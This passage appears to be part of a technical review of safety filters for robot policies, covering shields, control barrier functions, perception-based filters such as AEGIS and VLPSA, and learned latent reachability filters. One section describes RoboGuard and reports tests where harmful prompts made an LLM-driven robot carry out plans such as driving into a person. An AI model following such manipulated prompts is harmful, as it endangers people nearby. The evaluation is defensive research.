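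High rewards during training with a shield don't show that a policy could perform well without it. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extended the *Snake* experiments to neural networks, and the agents trained with a shield earned more reward during training, but the shield was running at the time. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) warns against suddenly removing a shield on which an agent has become "overly reliant". Its remedy is to apply the shield with a probability that falls gradually, so the agent starts to experience the consequences of its own mistakes. Allowing those mistakes makes sense in a simulator, but much less around people.

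*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) argues that a policy's dependence on its shield is no problem if the shield also runs in deployment. This is true as long as the shield never fails. A builder who trains a policy with a shield should make the robot stop whenever the shield is down, and should measure how the policy behaves without it. The evidence on dependence all comes from games and small simulations, so it is unknown how strongly a vision-language-action model (VLA) would come to depend on a shield.

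### Why shields struggle with motor commands

The first obstacle is the number of states. Corsi and colleagues' robot has three variables, two for position and one for heading, and their coarsest grid divides these into about 8,400 cells. A seven-joint arm has 14 variables, an angle and a speed for each joint. With 20 values for each variable, that makes about 1.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> cells, not counting any objects or people around the arm. Marking each cell as safe or losing with one bit would take about 200 petabytes. Compressed representations help, but Corsi and colleagues already use them, and their finest grid for three variables still took 19 minutes. The grid also can't be avoided in general. Könighofer and colleagues note in their survey that computing the least restrictive shield for continuous systems is undecidable, meaning that no program can do it in every case.

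Even with unlimited computing power, someone would have to supply a model of the environment. For a bag of flour in a gripper, the model would have to list every way the bag might sag, slip or tear. The proof no longer applies if the list leaves something out, but if it includes everything imaginable, hardly any motion counts as safe and the shield stops the arm from moving. The shield also requires input on which statements are true, such as "the gripper is above water", and on a real robot this input comes from a camera and a detector that can make mistakes.

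Some researchers use temporal logic without a proof that the rules will be followed. In *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (Zoellner, Manganaris and colleagues, 2026), a policy proposes several action chunks, and a learned predictor estimates which statements each chunk will make true next, such as "the light is on". An automaton built from the instruction then scores each chunk by how close it is likely to bring the instruction to completion, with a score of zero for outcomes that make completion impossible. The robot executes the chunk with the highest score. This method works on continuous commands, including on a real robot, and needs no hand-written model of how actions lead to those outcomes. But the predictor can be wrong, and the robot executes the highest-scoring chunk even if all of them are bad. *Logic-VLA* (2026) gives the formula to the VLA as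 extra input, so the model can learn to follow it, but nothing outside the model enforces it.

Barrier functions, the subject of the next section, avoid the grid by checking how fast the robot approaches the edge of the safe set.

### Shielding skills and tool calls

Shields work much better one level up, where an orchestrator calls skills such as "pick up the phone" or "move to the sink". There are few skills, each takes seconds, and the state can be as simple as what the gripper holds and where the arm is. The model still has to include the ways a skill can fail. If the VLA sometimes drops what it carries, then holding a phone over a full sink is like standing in cell 4, and the shield has to block moving the phone to the sink as well as releasing it there.

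*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey et al., 2025) presents RoboGuard, a temporal-logic guardrail for a mobile robot whose plans come from a language model. An engineer gives it general rules, in this case to respect privacy, harm nobody and avoid hazardous areas. A second language model turns these rules into specific formulas, such as one forbidding a certain "goto" call, using a list of the functions the robot can call and a map of nearby regions and objects. This second model never receives the user's messages, so a malicious user can't manipulate it directly. A program then checks the planned calls against an automaton built from the formulas. If the plan passes, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the guardrail substitutes a plan that satisfies the formulas.

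When the team told the robot to find a person and drive into them, RoboGuard first let the robot explore because there was nobody on the map. Once a person appeared, RoboGuard wrote a new rule and blocked the robot from approaching them.

The RoboGuard tests used 70 harmful prompts in three kinds of simulated environment. Under the strongest attack prepared in advance, the robot carried out the harmful plan in 92.3% of cases without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. An attacker who could read the guardrail's internal state raised the rate with RoboGuard to 5.2%. On a real robot, RoboGuard stopped all 35 attacks. It also allowed all ten harmless tasks, but ten is too few to show that false alarms are rare.

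Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan always satisfies the formulas, but not that the formulas are right. The remaining failures came from missing or wrong formulas, such as when the language model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. In one set of tests, removing the model's step-by-step reasoning raised the attack success rate from 4.3% to 12.8%. RoboGuard also depends on an accurate map, and the team notes that temporal logic may not suit cases where the robot's dynamics are critical. RoboGuard checks the sequence of calls but does not solve a game against an opponent who picks the worst outcome. In the corridor, it could reject a plan to drive to cell 5, but it could not predict the slide from cell 4.

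## Filtering continuous commands with barrier functions

A control barrier function (CBF) replaces the shield's grid with a formula. An engineer writes a function *h* of the state *x* that is non-negative on the safe set and negative outside it, such as the distance between the gripper and a glass, minus a margin of 5 cm. Each time the policy outputs a command, a small program calculates how fast the command would lower *h*. If *h* would fall too fast, the program substitutes the closest command that keeps the rate within the limit.

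### Why the robot stays in the safe set

One way to keep the robot inside the safe set would be to never let *h* fall, but *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) notes that this is too restrictive in the interior of the set. A gripper that had moved 40 cm away from the glass could never return to 30 cm, although both distances are harmless. A barrier filter requires only that

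d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*,

where *α* is a positive number that the engineer chooses. Far from the glass, *h* is large and the gripper may approach quickly. The permitted speed shrinks along with *h*, and at the edge, where *h* = 0, the gripper may not move any closer.

The proof that this works is short. Moving *αh* to the left side and multiplying by e<sup>*αt*</sup>, which is always positive, gives

d/d*t* (e<sup>*αt*</sup>*h*) = e<sup>*αt*</sup>(d*h*/d*t* + *αh*) ≥ 0.

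So e<sup>*αt*</sup>*h* never decreases, which means *h*(*t*) ≥ *h*(0)e<sup>−*αt*</sup>. If *h* starts at zero or above, it can approach zero but never go below it. If the robot is already outside the safe set, where *h* is negative, the condition forces *h* to rise, so the filter steers the robot back.

Like the shield's proof, this one holds for any policy. It assumes that some command always satisfies the condition, and *h* is a control barrier function only if that is true at every state in a region around the safe set. The full theorem, given in *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), is that if *h* is such a function and its gradient is never zero on the safe set's edge, then any controller that picks only allowed commands keeps the system safe, provided the commands don't jump as the state changes.

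Finding a valid *h* is easy for a robot that takes velocity commands near a stationary object. Standing still leaves *h* unchanged, so it is always allowed inside the safe set. For a heavy arm that can't stop instantly, *h* also has to depend on speed.

### Finding the closest allowed command

Engineers usually write the dynamics as d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*. Here *f* is how the state changes by itself and *g*(*x*)*u* is the effect of the command *u*. By the chain rule, d*h*/d*t* = ∇*h* · (*f* + *gu*), which is linear in *u*. At any moment, the condition therefore divides the possible commands with a flat plane and allows everything on one side. The filter solves

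minimise ‖*u* − *u*<sub>policy</sub>‖² subject to ∇*h*(*x*) · (*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*) ≥ −*αh*(*x*).

This is a quadratic program because it minimizes a squared distance subject to linear constraints. Each extra obstacle, or extra part of the robot to protect, adds one constraint.

With a single obstacle, the solution fits on one line. Suppose the command is the gripper's velocity *v*, and *n* is an arrow of length 1 pointing from the glass to the gripper. Then

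*v* = *v*<sub>policy</sub> + max(0, −*αh* − *n* · *v*<sub>policy</sub>) *n*.

If the policy's speed towards the glass is at most *αh*, the second term is zero and the command passes through unchanged. Otherwise, the filter removes only the excess speed towards the glass and leaves sideways motion unchanged, so the gripper tends to slide around the obstacle.

### A gripper approaching a glass

Suppose *h* is the distance minus 5 cm, *α* is 2 per second, and the policy commands 0.5 m/s straight at the glass.

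| Distance to glass | *h* | Highest speed allowed | Speed executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cm | 35 cm | 0.70 m/s | 0.50 m/s |
| 30 cm | 25 cm | 0.50 m/s | 0.50 m/s |
| 15 cm | 10 cm | 0.20 m/s | 0.20 m/s |
| 7 cm | 2 cm | 0.04 m/s | 0.04 m/s |
| 5 cm | 0 cm | 0 m/s | 0 m/s |

The filter does nothing until the gripper is 30 cm from the glass, and by 15 cm it has cut the speed to 0.2 m/s. A larger *α* makes the filter brake later, which interferes less with the task but leaves less room for error. With *α* = 10, the gripper keeps its full speed until it is 10 cm from the glass.

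The proof treats time as continuous, but a LIBERO arm holds each command for 50 ms. During one such step, the fastest allowed approach reduces *h* by 10% at *α* = 2 and by 50% at *α* = 10. If *α* is above 20, a single step can move the gripper out of the safe region, even though the command satisfied the condition when the step began. Some filters therefore use a stepwise version of the condition, *h*<sub>k+1</sub> ≥ (1 − *γ*)*h*<sub>k</sub> with *γ* between 0 and 1, so that one step can reduce *h* by at most a fraction *γ*.

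Now suppose someone slides the glass towards the gripper at 5 cm/s, and the filter measures the distance correctly but treats the glass as stationary. The policy keeps pushing forward as fast as the filter allows, so in centimetres and seconds

d*h*/d*t* = −2*h* − 5.

This settles at *h* = −2.5 cm. The gripper ends up 2.5 cm from the glass, half the chosen margin, and backs away at the glass's speed of 5 cm/s. With a margin of 2 cm, the glass would have hit the gripper. In general, the breach equals the obstacle's speed divided by *α*, so *α* = 10 would reduce it to 0.5 cm. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed system stays inside a "relaxation" of the safe set, a somewhat larger set that contains it.

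Including the glass's own motion in d*h*/d*t* fixes this. At 15 cm, the speed limit then drops from 20 to 15 cm/s, and *h* no longer goes below zero. But the filter must now measure the glass's velocity as well as its position.

### From a camera image to a constraint

A VLA receives images, so the filter isn't given a formula for the distance to the glass. *VLSA* (December 2025) presents AEGIS as the first system to put a barrier filter on a VLA. AEGIS builds the constraint in six steps, and the first four run once, before the arm moves.

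1. A vision-language model receives the camera image and the instruction and names the single object most likely to get in the arm's way, such as "Red milk carton".
2. A detector called Grounding DINO searches the image for that name. AEGIS keeps only the box with the highest confidence.
3. Depth readings turn the pixels in the box into points in space. AEGIS merges the points from two cameras, removes those outside the workspace, discards the 20% farthest from the centre and keeps the largest cluster.
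4. AEGIS fits the smallest ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, that contains the remaining points. Another ellipsoid, of fixed size, surrounds the gripper.
5. The gap between the two ellipsoids serves as *h*. To calculate it, the program places a flat plane against the gripper's ellipsoid, measures how far the obstacle's ellipsoid is from the plane, and rotates the plane to make that distance as large as possible.
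6. The quadratic program corrects each command, with *α* = 10. This takes 0.356 ms on a desktop graphics card.

The ellipsoid makes the mathematics easy, but it encloses usable empty space around objects with hollows or handles. Because the model identifies only one object, AEGIS does not protect anything else on the table.

### How well AEGIS works

The arm rarely hits anything in the original LIBERO tasks, so the AEGIS team built a harder version called SafeLIBERO. It uses 16 tasks from LIBERO's Spatial, Object, Goal and Long suites. Each task has two levels, with an everyday object placed near the target on Level I and directly in the arm's path on Level II. Each of the 32 scenarios is run 50 times, for a total of 1,600 runs. A collision doesn't end a run, so the robot can knock something over and still complete the task.

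| Policy | Can the gripper rotate? | Runs without a collision | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | No | 18.69% | 50.88% |
| π0.5 with AEGIS | No | 77.85% | 68.13% |
| π0.5 | Yes | 17.1% | 57.8% |
| π0.5 with AEGIS | Yes | 68.9% | 67.5% |

The best-known figure, 77.85%, comes from tests in which no model could rotate the gripper. The tasks mostly involve grasping from above, according to the *VLSA* project page. Most real jobs need rotation, so 68.9% is the better estimate of what the filter achieves.

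AEGIS also raised task success, because the unfiltered arm often knocked over obstacles that then hid the target. But on the Long suite, it lowered success from 54.3% to 46.3% when the gripper could rotate. One reason the team gives for failures after a successful detour is that the filter can push the arm into positions that the training data rarely covered, such as unusually high above the table, where the policy may behave erratically.

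Two other groups have rerun AEGIS on the same scenes. Agarwal and Raghunathan found no collision in 69% of runs. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, found none in 73%, using somewhat different rules for counting collisions. Both reruns confirm the improvement, but also a remaining failure rate of about three runs in ten. Wilkinson and colleagues gave AEGIS the correct name of the obstacle instead of asking a model, and it still collided in 27% of runs, so wrong names probably cause only a small share of the failures.

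### Obstacles that move

AEGIS measures the obstacle only once, so if the obstacle then moves, the filter keeps the arm away from the obstacle's old position. KNOWS, the filter by Park and colleagues, solves this by locating every object again at each step. It also removes the need to choose which object to avoid, because it treats everything as an obstacle except the object that the policy is reaching for.

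KNOWS finds that object using the policy's attention. π0.5 contains a transformer, a network with many attention heads, each of which calculates how strongly every patch of the image should influence the output. Park and colleagues scored all of π0.5's heads in four runs and picked the one that attended most to the current target. During operation, KNOWS adds up how much of that head's attention falls on each object over the last few frames, then divides by the object's visible area so that large objects don't score higher just because of their size. If one object scores clearly higher than the others, KNOWS exempts it from the filter. Otherwise, it treats the whole scene as obstacles.

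The team added a Level III to SafeLIBERO, in which the obstacle moves into the way for 1.5 seconds and then stops. They compared KNOWS with a simplified version of AEGIS that gets the obstacle's exact position at the start and never updates it. The table shows their results averaged over the four suites.

| Filter | Collisions, still obstacle | Safe-success, still obstacle | Collisions, moving obstacle | Safe-success, moving obstacle |
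|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 16% | 76% | 21% |
| Exact position at the start only | 21% | 59% | 71% | 26% |
| KNOWS | 27% | 57% | 27% | 56% |

A filter that uses an outdated obstacle position is hardly better than no filter. KNOWS does about as well with moving obstacles as with still ones. On still obstacles, it does only slightly worse than the simplified AEGIS, even though it has to find them with cameras.

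Besides requiring access to the network's internal values, this method has the drawback that attention reveals where the policy is going but not whether it should go there. If the policy reaches for a kitchen knife by mistake, KNOWS will exempt the knife.

Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter handles only one named hazard, which it tracks with optical flow. They tested what the tracking adds by using a hazard that slides 30 cm from its starting point at 5 cm/s.

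| Information about the hazard | Collisions | Safe-success |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 46.0% | 42.2% |
| Position at the start only | 30.3% | 45.5% |
| Repeated detection | 30.1% | 45.8% |
| Optical flow | 22.4% | 56.4% |
| Exact shape and motion | 18.4% | 60.1% |

Rerunning the detector barely helped. To avoid jumping to the wrong object, the system accepted a new detection only within 5 cm of the last accepted position. Once the hazard had moved farther than that, the system rejected correct detections. Refitting the ellipsoid each time also made its shape flicker, which raised collisions by 8.8 percentage points for a stationary hazard. KNOWS and the optical-flow filter avoid the flicker by fitting the shape once and updating only its centre, which assumes that the hazard doesn't tip over or turn much.

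### Forearms and held objects

AEGIS and KNOWS protect only the gripper, so the forearm can still knock a glass off the counter. Agarwal and Raghunathan place five ellipsoids over the gripper, wrist and forearm, which leaves the elbow and upper arm unprotected. Each ellipsoid adds a constraint to the same quadratic program.

Covering the extra links reduced the collision rate from 31.3% to 25.2% with a stationary hazard and the same camera data. Across six conditions, five of them with a moving hazard, the complete filter cut the collision rate from 65.62% to 27.27% and raised the safe-success rate from 29.35% to 50.43%. In the same conditions, AEGIS had a collision rate of 35.74% and a safe-success rate of 44.90%, though the difference in safe-success was not statistically significant.

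The collision rate, counting only runs in which the robot touched the hazard and not every slight disturbance, fell from 53.85% to 13.17%. The filter also made the remaining collisions milder. In the tests with stationary hazards, the median displacement in runs with a collision fell from 14.8 cm to 3.3 cm.

A real SO-101, a small tabletop robot arm, touched the hazard in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It finished the task in 11 runs with the filter and 13 without. The drop in contacts is unlikely to be luck, but with so few runs, the true contact rate with the filter could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 46%.

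A gripper command doesn't determine where the forearm goes, because an arm with seven joints can hold its gripper in one place with the elbow in many positions. To protect the forearm, Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter estimates the forearm's motion on the assumption that the joints move as little as possible. The controller in their simulator may move them differently, so the estimate can be wrong.

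VLPSA, the system by Wilkinson and colleagues, avoids the guess by filtering the velocities of the joints themselves. It also replaces the ellipsoids with a map of all occupied space, built from depth sensors. To get *h* from the map, it solves Poisson's equation,

∂²*h*/∂*x*² + ∂²*h*/∂*y*² + ∂²*h*/∂*z*² = *f*, with *f* < 0 in free space and *h* = 0 on every surface.

The solution resembles the temperature in an evenly heated room where all the surfaces are kept at zero degrees. It is zero at every obstacle and positive and smooth everywhere else, whatever shape the obstacles have.

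VLPSA then applies the barrier condition at hundreds of points spread over the robot's surface. It enlarges the obstacles by the spacing between these points to cover the gaps. When the robot picks something up, VLPSA adds points on a box around the held object and protects the object like another part of the arm.

Solving the equation on a fine grid is slow. For a workspace 2.4 metres across, a full update takes 262 ms with 1 cm cells. Using 3 cm cells overall and 1 cm cells around the task cuts this to 8.5 ms, which is fast enough for a control loop.

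Wilkinson and colleagues tested VLPSA on SafeLIBERO's first two levels.

| Filter | Runs without a collision | Task success | Safe-success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| AEGIS | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| VLPSA without held-object points | 76.7% | 52.2% | 38.0% |
| VLPSA | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

VLPSA had a third as many collisions as AEGIS, and most of that reduction came from protecting the held object. But it was no better at finishing tasks safely. In 39% of its runs, the robot hit nothing but failed to do the task, compared with 19% for AEGIS. Some of these failures happened because the policy kept reaching for an object that the filter blocked it from touching. Others happened because the task needed a longer detour than a filter can plan, since a filter corrects only the next command. VLPSA is the better choice if a collision means a broken glass and a failure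 means asking again, but it would be a poor choice for a robot that has to finish its work without help.

VLPSA also ran on a full-size Franka arm with two lidars and two stereo cameras. In one continuous trial, the arm put a banana in a bowl twice while a person and a ball kept getting in the way, and *h* stayed positive throughout. This shows that whole-body filtering can run in real time on hardware, but one trial is too few to estimate how often it fails.

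### Filtering whole chunks

A filter that corrects every command separately can make the arm jitter, because it reacts to each small change in the estimated distance. The corrections may also add up until the arm is far from the path that the policy planned. Cui and colleagues therefore filter a whole action chunk at once on their real robot. For a chunk of commands *u*<sub>0</sub>, *u*<sub>1</sub> and so on, their program solves

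minimise Σ‖*u*<sub>k</sub> − *u*<sub>k,policy</sub>‖² + *λ*Σ‖*u*<sub>k</sub> − *u*<sub>k−1</sub>‖² + *ρ*Σ*ξ*<sub>k</sub>

subject to *h*<sub>k+1</sub> ≥ (1 − *γ*)*h*<sub>k</sub> − *ξ*<sub>k</sub> and *ξ*<sub>k</sub> ≥ 0 for every step *k*.

The first term keeps the chunk close to the one the policy proposed, and the *λ* term penalises sudden changes between commands. The slack *ξ*<sub>k</sub> lets the program break the barrier condition, with a penalty set by *ρ*. The program can then return a chunk even when no safe one exists, but the hard limit becomes a soft one. If *h* is zero and the slack is 1 cm, the arm may go 1 cm past the edge.

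Cui and colleagues demonstrated the filter on a π0 policy that had to move a bowl to a plate while a fragile bottle stood in the way. The arm knocked the bottle over without the filter, but went around it and finished the task when the filter was on. They report this as a single case and give no failure rates.

Chunk-level filtering is also slow to react. A chunk of ten commands at LIBERO's rate lasts half a second, in which a glass sliding at 5 cm/s moves 2.5 cm and a person's hand at 1 m/s moves half a metre. VLPSA gets smooth motion differently, by treating the chunk as a path to follow and filtering the joint velocities 150 times a second. Its program also has slack, but only on how closely the arm follows the path, so the arm falls behind the plan instead of reducing the safety margin.

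### What the guarantee covers

*VLSA* claims "theoretical guarantees" in its abstract, but AEGIS collided in 22% to 31% of the team's own runs. The theorem guarantees that the gripper will not hit the obstacle if the scene assessment is accurate and the two ellipsoids fully enclose the gripper and the obstacle, so collisions can still occur when those conditions aren't met. Agarwal and Raghunathan list the assumptions behind their own filter and say which ones the real system relaxes, and other teams make similar admissions.

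| Assumption | In deployment |
|---|---|
| The filter has the hazard's exact shape and position | Agarwal and Raghunathan estimate both from camera and depth images. For stationary hazards, the median error in the centre was 2.1 cm. |
| The hazard stands still, or the filter includes its velocity | Their program has no velocity term, and the position updates only at every fifth command. |
| The filter acts continuously | The robot holds each command for a full control step. |
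| The robot moves as the model predicts | Park and colleagues treat the controller that moves the joints as a black box. Wilkinson and colleagues need the joints to follow the commanded velocity closely. |
| The robot starts inside the safe set | Wilkinson and colleagues note that an object on a table is already touching something when the robot picks it up. |
| The program has a solution | Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter executes the policy's original command when there is none. |

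Given these gaps, Agarwal and Raghunathan describe their reduction in collisions as "an empirical result", and Park and colleagues call their *h* "a practical safety margin rather than a formal collision-free certificate". The numbers for all of these filters are best read as empirical results rather than formal guarantees.

The last row of the table is the most worrying. Suppose the gripper has one glass 4 cm to its left and another 4 cm to its right, with the 5 cm margin and *α* = 2 from before. Each constraint requires the gripper to back away at 2 cm/s or more, which it can't do in both directions, so the program has no solution. If every *h* is at least zero and the program treats the hazards as stationary, a solution always exists, because standing still satisfies every constraint. So unless the solver fails, Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter passes on the raw command only when it estimates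 that the robot is already too close to a hazard, which is when an unfiltered command is most dangerous.

KNOWS stops the arm instead. That is much better, although a moving object can still hit a stationary arm, and choosing a good fallback is a separate problem. VLPSA can also be left with no safe command if an obstacle approaches faster than the joints can move away. A builder should find out what a filter does when it has no safe command before looking at its collision rate, and should log how often this happens.

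Perception errors seem to explain only part of the remaining collisions. The AEGIS team attributes them mainly to perception "rather than the control logic", while adding that unguarded parts of the arm may occasionally collide. But when Agarwal and Raghunathan gave the filter the hazard's exact shape and motion, the robot still collided in 21.9% of runs with only the gripper protected and in 14.4% with all five ellipsoids. The held object is a likely cause, since none of the five ellipsoids covers it and VLPSA's results improved so much when its filter did.

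Making the margin larger than all the errors combined can recover part of the guarantee. For the sliding hazard, ignoring its speed uses up 5 ÷ 10 = 0.5 cm of the margin at *α* = 10. The tracker's position error was 4.8 to 5.0 cm, about ten times as much, so a builder who wants a smaller margin should work on perception first. The margin also has to cover the worst error, not just a typical one. On a crowded counter, 5 cm or more of extra space around every object would put many items out of reach.

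In practice, a filter remains useful even when its guarantee no longer holds. In the tests with stationary hazards, the filter kept 92% of its reduction in collisions when the ellipsoid was shifted by 2.5 cm, and 73% when it was shifted by 5 cm. But some errors are too large for any margin to cover. In 6 of 624 runs, the vision-language model gave a plausible but wrong name, and the filter guarded the wrong object for the whole run. The overall collision rate was the same as with correct names, so only a check of individual runs would have revealed the mistake.

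## Learning a safety filter when the danger has no simple geometry

A barrier filter needs a distance to measure, and some hazards don't have one. If a robot lifts an open bag of flour by its closed end, the flour pours out, although the gripper never comes near anything it should avoid. It would be very hard to write a formula for exactly when the flour will spill, but a person can easily tell from a photo whether it has spilled.

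A latent safety filter starts from photos like these. One part learns to predict the result of each movement. Another uses Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, to work out which situations will end in a spill whatever the robot does next.

### Finding the point of no return

Reachability uses two functions. The margin function *ℓ* is negative if the failure has happened and positive if it hasn't. The value function *V* is the lowest margin the robot will reach if it does everything it can from now on to avoid failure, so if *V* is negative, failure is certain.

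A cart that rolls towards a wall at 1 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s² needs 1² ÷ (2 × 2) = 0.25 m to stop. The margin is the distance to the wall, and the best way to avoid the wall is to brake at once, so *V* is the current distance minus 0.25 m.

| Distance to wall (*ℓ*) | *V* | If the cart brakes now |
|---|---|---|
| 40 cm | 15 cm | It stops 15 cm short |
| 28 cm | 3 cm | It stops 3 cm short |
| 25 cm | 0 cm | It stops just as it reaches the wall |
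| 20 cm | −5 cm | It hits the wall at 0.45 m/s |

At 20 cm the cart hasn't touched anything, but it is already too late.

The states with a negative value are the continuous version of a shield's losing set, and a program finds them in a similar way, by working backwards from failure. The value function has to satisfy

*V*(*s*) = min{ *ℓ*(*s*), max<sub>a</sub> *V*(*f*(*s*, *a*)) }

at every state *s*. In words, the worst margin from here on is either the current margin or the worst margin after the best possible action, whichever is lower.

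To check a command, the filter predicts the next state and looks up its value. If the value is above a small threshold, the command goes through. Otherwise a safety policy takes over and always picks the action with the highest value. Suppose the cart is 28 cm from the wall and the task policy's command would keep it at full speed for another 50 ms. That would bring the cart to 23 cm, where *V* is −2 cm, so the filter brakes instead.

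An exact value function can also serve as the barrier function *h* from the previous section, even for a heavy arm that can't stop instantly. But computing it requires a model of the dynamics and a grid over all states, the same two requirements that make shields difficult to use.

### Learning the value function from camera images

In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) replaced the model, the margin function and the grid with learned networks. Their main hardware test used an open bag of Skittles. They built the filter in four steps.

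1. They recorded 1,300 runs on a real arm. In 1,000 of them the arm moved at random, in 150 it picked up the bag without spilling, and in 150 it spilled.
2. They trained a world model. Its encoder turns the camera images into a latent state *z*, a list of numbers that summarises the scene. A second network predicts the next latent state from recent ones and the robot's actions.
3. They labelled the images in which sweets had visibly spilled. A small classifier learned to give these a negative score and all others a positive one. This score is the margin *ℓ*(*z*).
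4. They computed *V* by reinforcement learning. The safety policy practised inside the world model, so it spilled no real sweets while learning.

The latent state had about 98,000 numbers, far too many for a grid. Step 4 therefore approximates the solution of a slightly different equation,

*V*(*z*) = (1 − *γ*) *ℓ*(*z*) + *γ* min{ *ℓ*(*z*), max<sub>a</sub> *V*(*z*′) },

where *z*′ is the predicted next state and *γ* is a little below 1, which makes repeated updates settle on a single answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards, so a long stretch of good behaviour can make up for one spill. The minimum in this equation largely prevents that.

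Step 3 takes the most human effort, and Nakamura and colleagues suggest that vision-language models could do the labelling. In August 2026, *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* tested how well eleven such models could tell whether a robot had disturbed an object it was supposed to avoid. The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 95% of the safe scenes but only 56% of the failures. A filter trained on its labels would learn from data in which nearly half of the failures were marked as safe.

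### Spilled sweets and toppled blocks

Nakamura and colleagues wanted a policy that would reliably spill, so they trained one on demonstrations with a bag they had sealed on the inside, which let operators lift it by the closed end without spilling. Given an open bag, this policy spilled in 11 of 15 runs and often lost about 85% of the Skittles. With the filter on, it spilled in 4 of 15, and three of those spills were a single Skittle each. The filter did not worsen the results of a good policy, which spilled one Skittle in 15 runs both with and without it. The improvement is probably real, but with 15 runs, the true spill rate with the filter could be anywhere from about 8% to 55%.

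In a simulated task, the arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch and tilt the red blocks as long as neither fell, so a filter that kept the arm away from them would have made the task impossible. Over 50 runs, the latent filter cut the share of runs in which a red block fell from 36% to 20% and raised the share of safe successes from 64% to 80%. In one run that ended in failure, the value turned negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip. The classifier didn't detect a failure until step 28, when they had fallen.

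The team also compared this with a filter that estimates the probability of failure and rejects actions when it exceeds a chosen limit. With a limit of 10%, blocks still fell in 28% of runs. With a limit of 5%, they fell in 22%, but the robot left the task unfinished in 70%.

The Skittles filter still worked when the team changed the colour of the bag or covered the table with a black cloth. It failed with bags of M&M's, which are stiffer. The team attributes the failure to the world model, which had only learned how a Skittles bag moves, even though the image encoder could match the new bags to the old ones. A builder should therefore also test the filter on objects that look similar to the training data but behave differently when the robot handles them.

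A much larger hardware test used a robot hand that turned objects such as a wineglass to 4,800 target positions. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) reports that a learned filter let the hand reach more targets before dropping something, but lowered its success rate on each target. For the better of two policies, that rate fell from 95.2% to 91.5%, or from 75.6% to 67.2% under a stricter tolerance.

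### Preventing the spill without stopping the task

The original latent filter gives full control of the arm to either the task policy or the safety policy. The safety policy's objective doesn't include lifting the bag, so the robot may stay safe but make no progress on the task. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) wanted a filter that makes small corrections, as a barrier filter does, and found two reasons why the existing value functions didn't allow this.

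The first is the yes-or-no classifier. Suppose the cart's margin were +1 anywhere in front of the wall and −1 beyond it. Without discounting, *V* would be +1 at 26 cm and −1 at 24 cm. Braking gently and driving on would get the same score until the last moment, when only full braking would keep the cart from hitting the wall. With distance as the margin, *V* falls steadily, so the filter can slow the cart gradually.

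The paper supports this with a theorem. If *L*<sub>ℓ</sub> and *L*<sub>V</sub> are the steepest slopes of the margin and value functions, then

*L*<sub>V</sub> ≤ *L*<sub>ℓ</sub> × max{ 1, (1 − *γ*)/(1 − *γL*<sub>f</sub>) }.

Here *L*<sub>f</sub> is the most that one step can multiply the gap between two nearby states, and the theorem requires *γL*<sub>f</sub> < 1. A smooth margin therefore gives a smooth value function, at least in systems that don't magnify small differences too quickly. The theorem gives only an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that a steep margin always causes trouble. The evidence for that comes from examples and experiments.

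The second reason is that the safety policy trains mostly on its own cautious movements and may never grasp the bag. The value function is therefore unreliable for the actions a task policy would take.

The team's filter, LatentCBF, changes three things. A penalty during training keeps the slope of the margin function moderate between safe and failed examples, using the same yes-or-no labels as before. Half of the practice data now comes from a task policy. And instead of switching, the filter samples thousands of possible actions and keeps those that satisfy a stepwise barrier condition,

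*Q*(*z*, *a*) ≥ *c* × *Q*(*z*, *a*<sub>safe</sub>), with *c* between 0 and 1.

*Q*(*z*, *a*) is the value of taking action *a* and then avoiding failure as well as possible, and *a*<sub>safe</sub> is the safety policy's choice. The full condition also subtracts a small safety margin from both sides. The robot executes the remaining action closest to the one its task policy proposed, or *a*<sub>safe</sub> if none remain. Checking 7,600 actions takes about 10 ms.

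The team tested each filter on the Skittles task 20 times from each of three starting positions, using a policy that sometimes grasped the bag badly.

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| All or nothing | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier condition, no slope penalty | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The all-or-nothing filter prevented every spill but completed no more lifts than the unfiltered policy. LatentCBF more than doubled the number of safe lifts. Most of that gain came from the starting position where the unfiltered policy always spilled. There, LatentCBF guided the arm to a better grasp in all 20 runs, while the all-or-nothing filter managed two safe lifts. From the position where the policy's grasp varied, LatentCBF still stalled in 60% of runs. The team notes that LatentCBF sometimes pushed the arm into situations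 that the task policy's training hadn't covered, a problem AEGIS also had.

No spills in 60 runs is a good result, though a filter with a true spill rate of 5% would also have none about one time in 20. The mixed training data also mattered. In a separate test that replayed an unsafe lift, a version trained without the mixed data moved erratically and spilled in 20% of runs.

### When the world model is wrong

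All of these filters depend on the world model's predictions, which are least reliable in situations that the training data rarely covers, and these usually include accidents. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe a simulated car that never entered a forbidden region in the training data. When they had the world model predict a drive into this region, the predicted car suddenly jumped to a safe place. A value function that learns from such predictions will rate driving into the region as safe.

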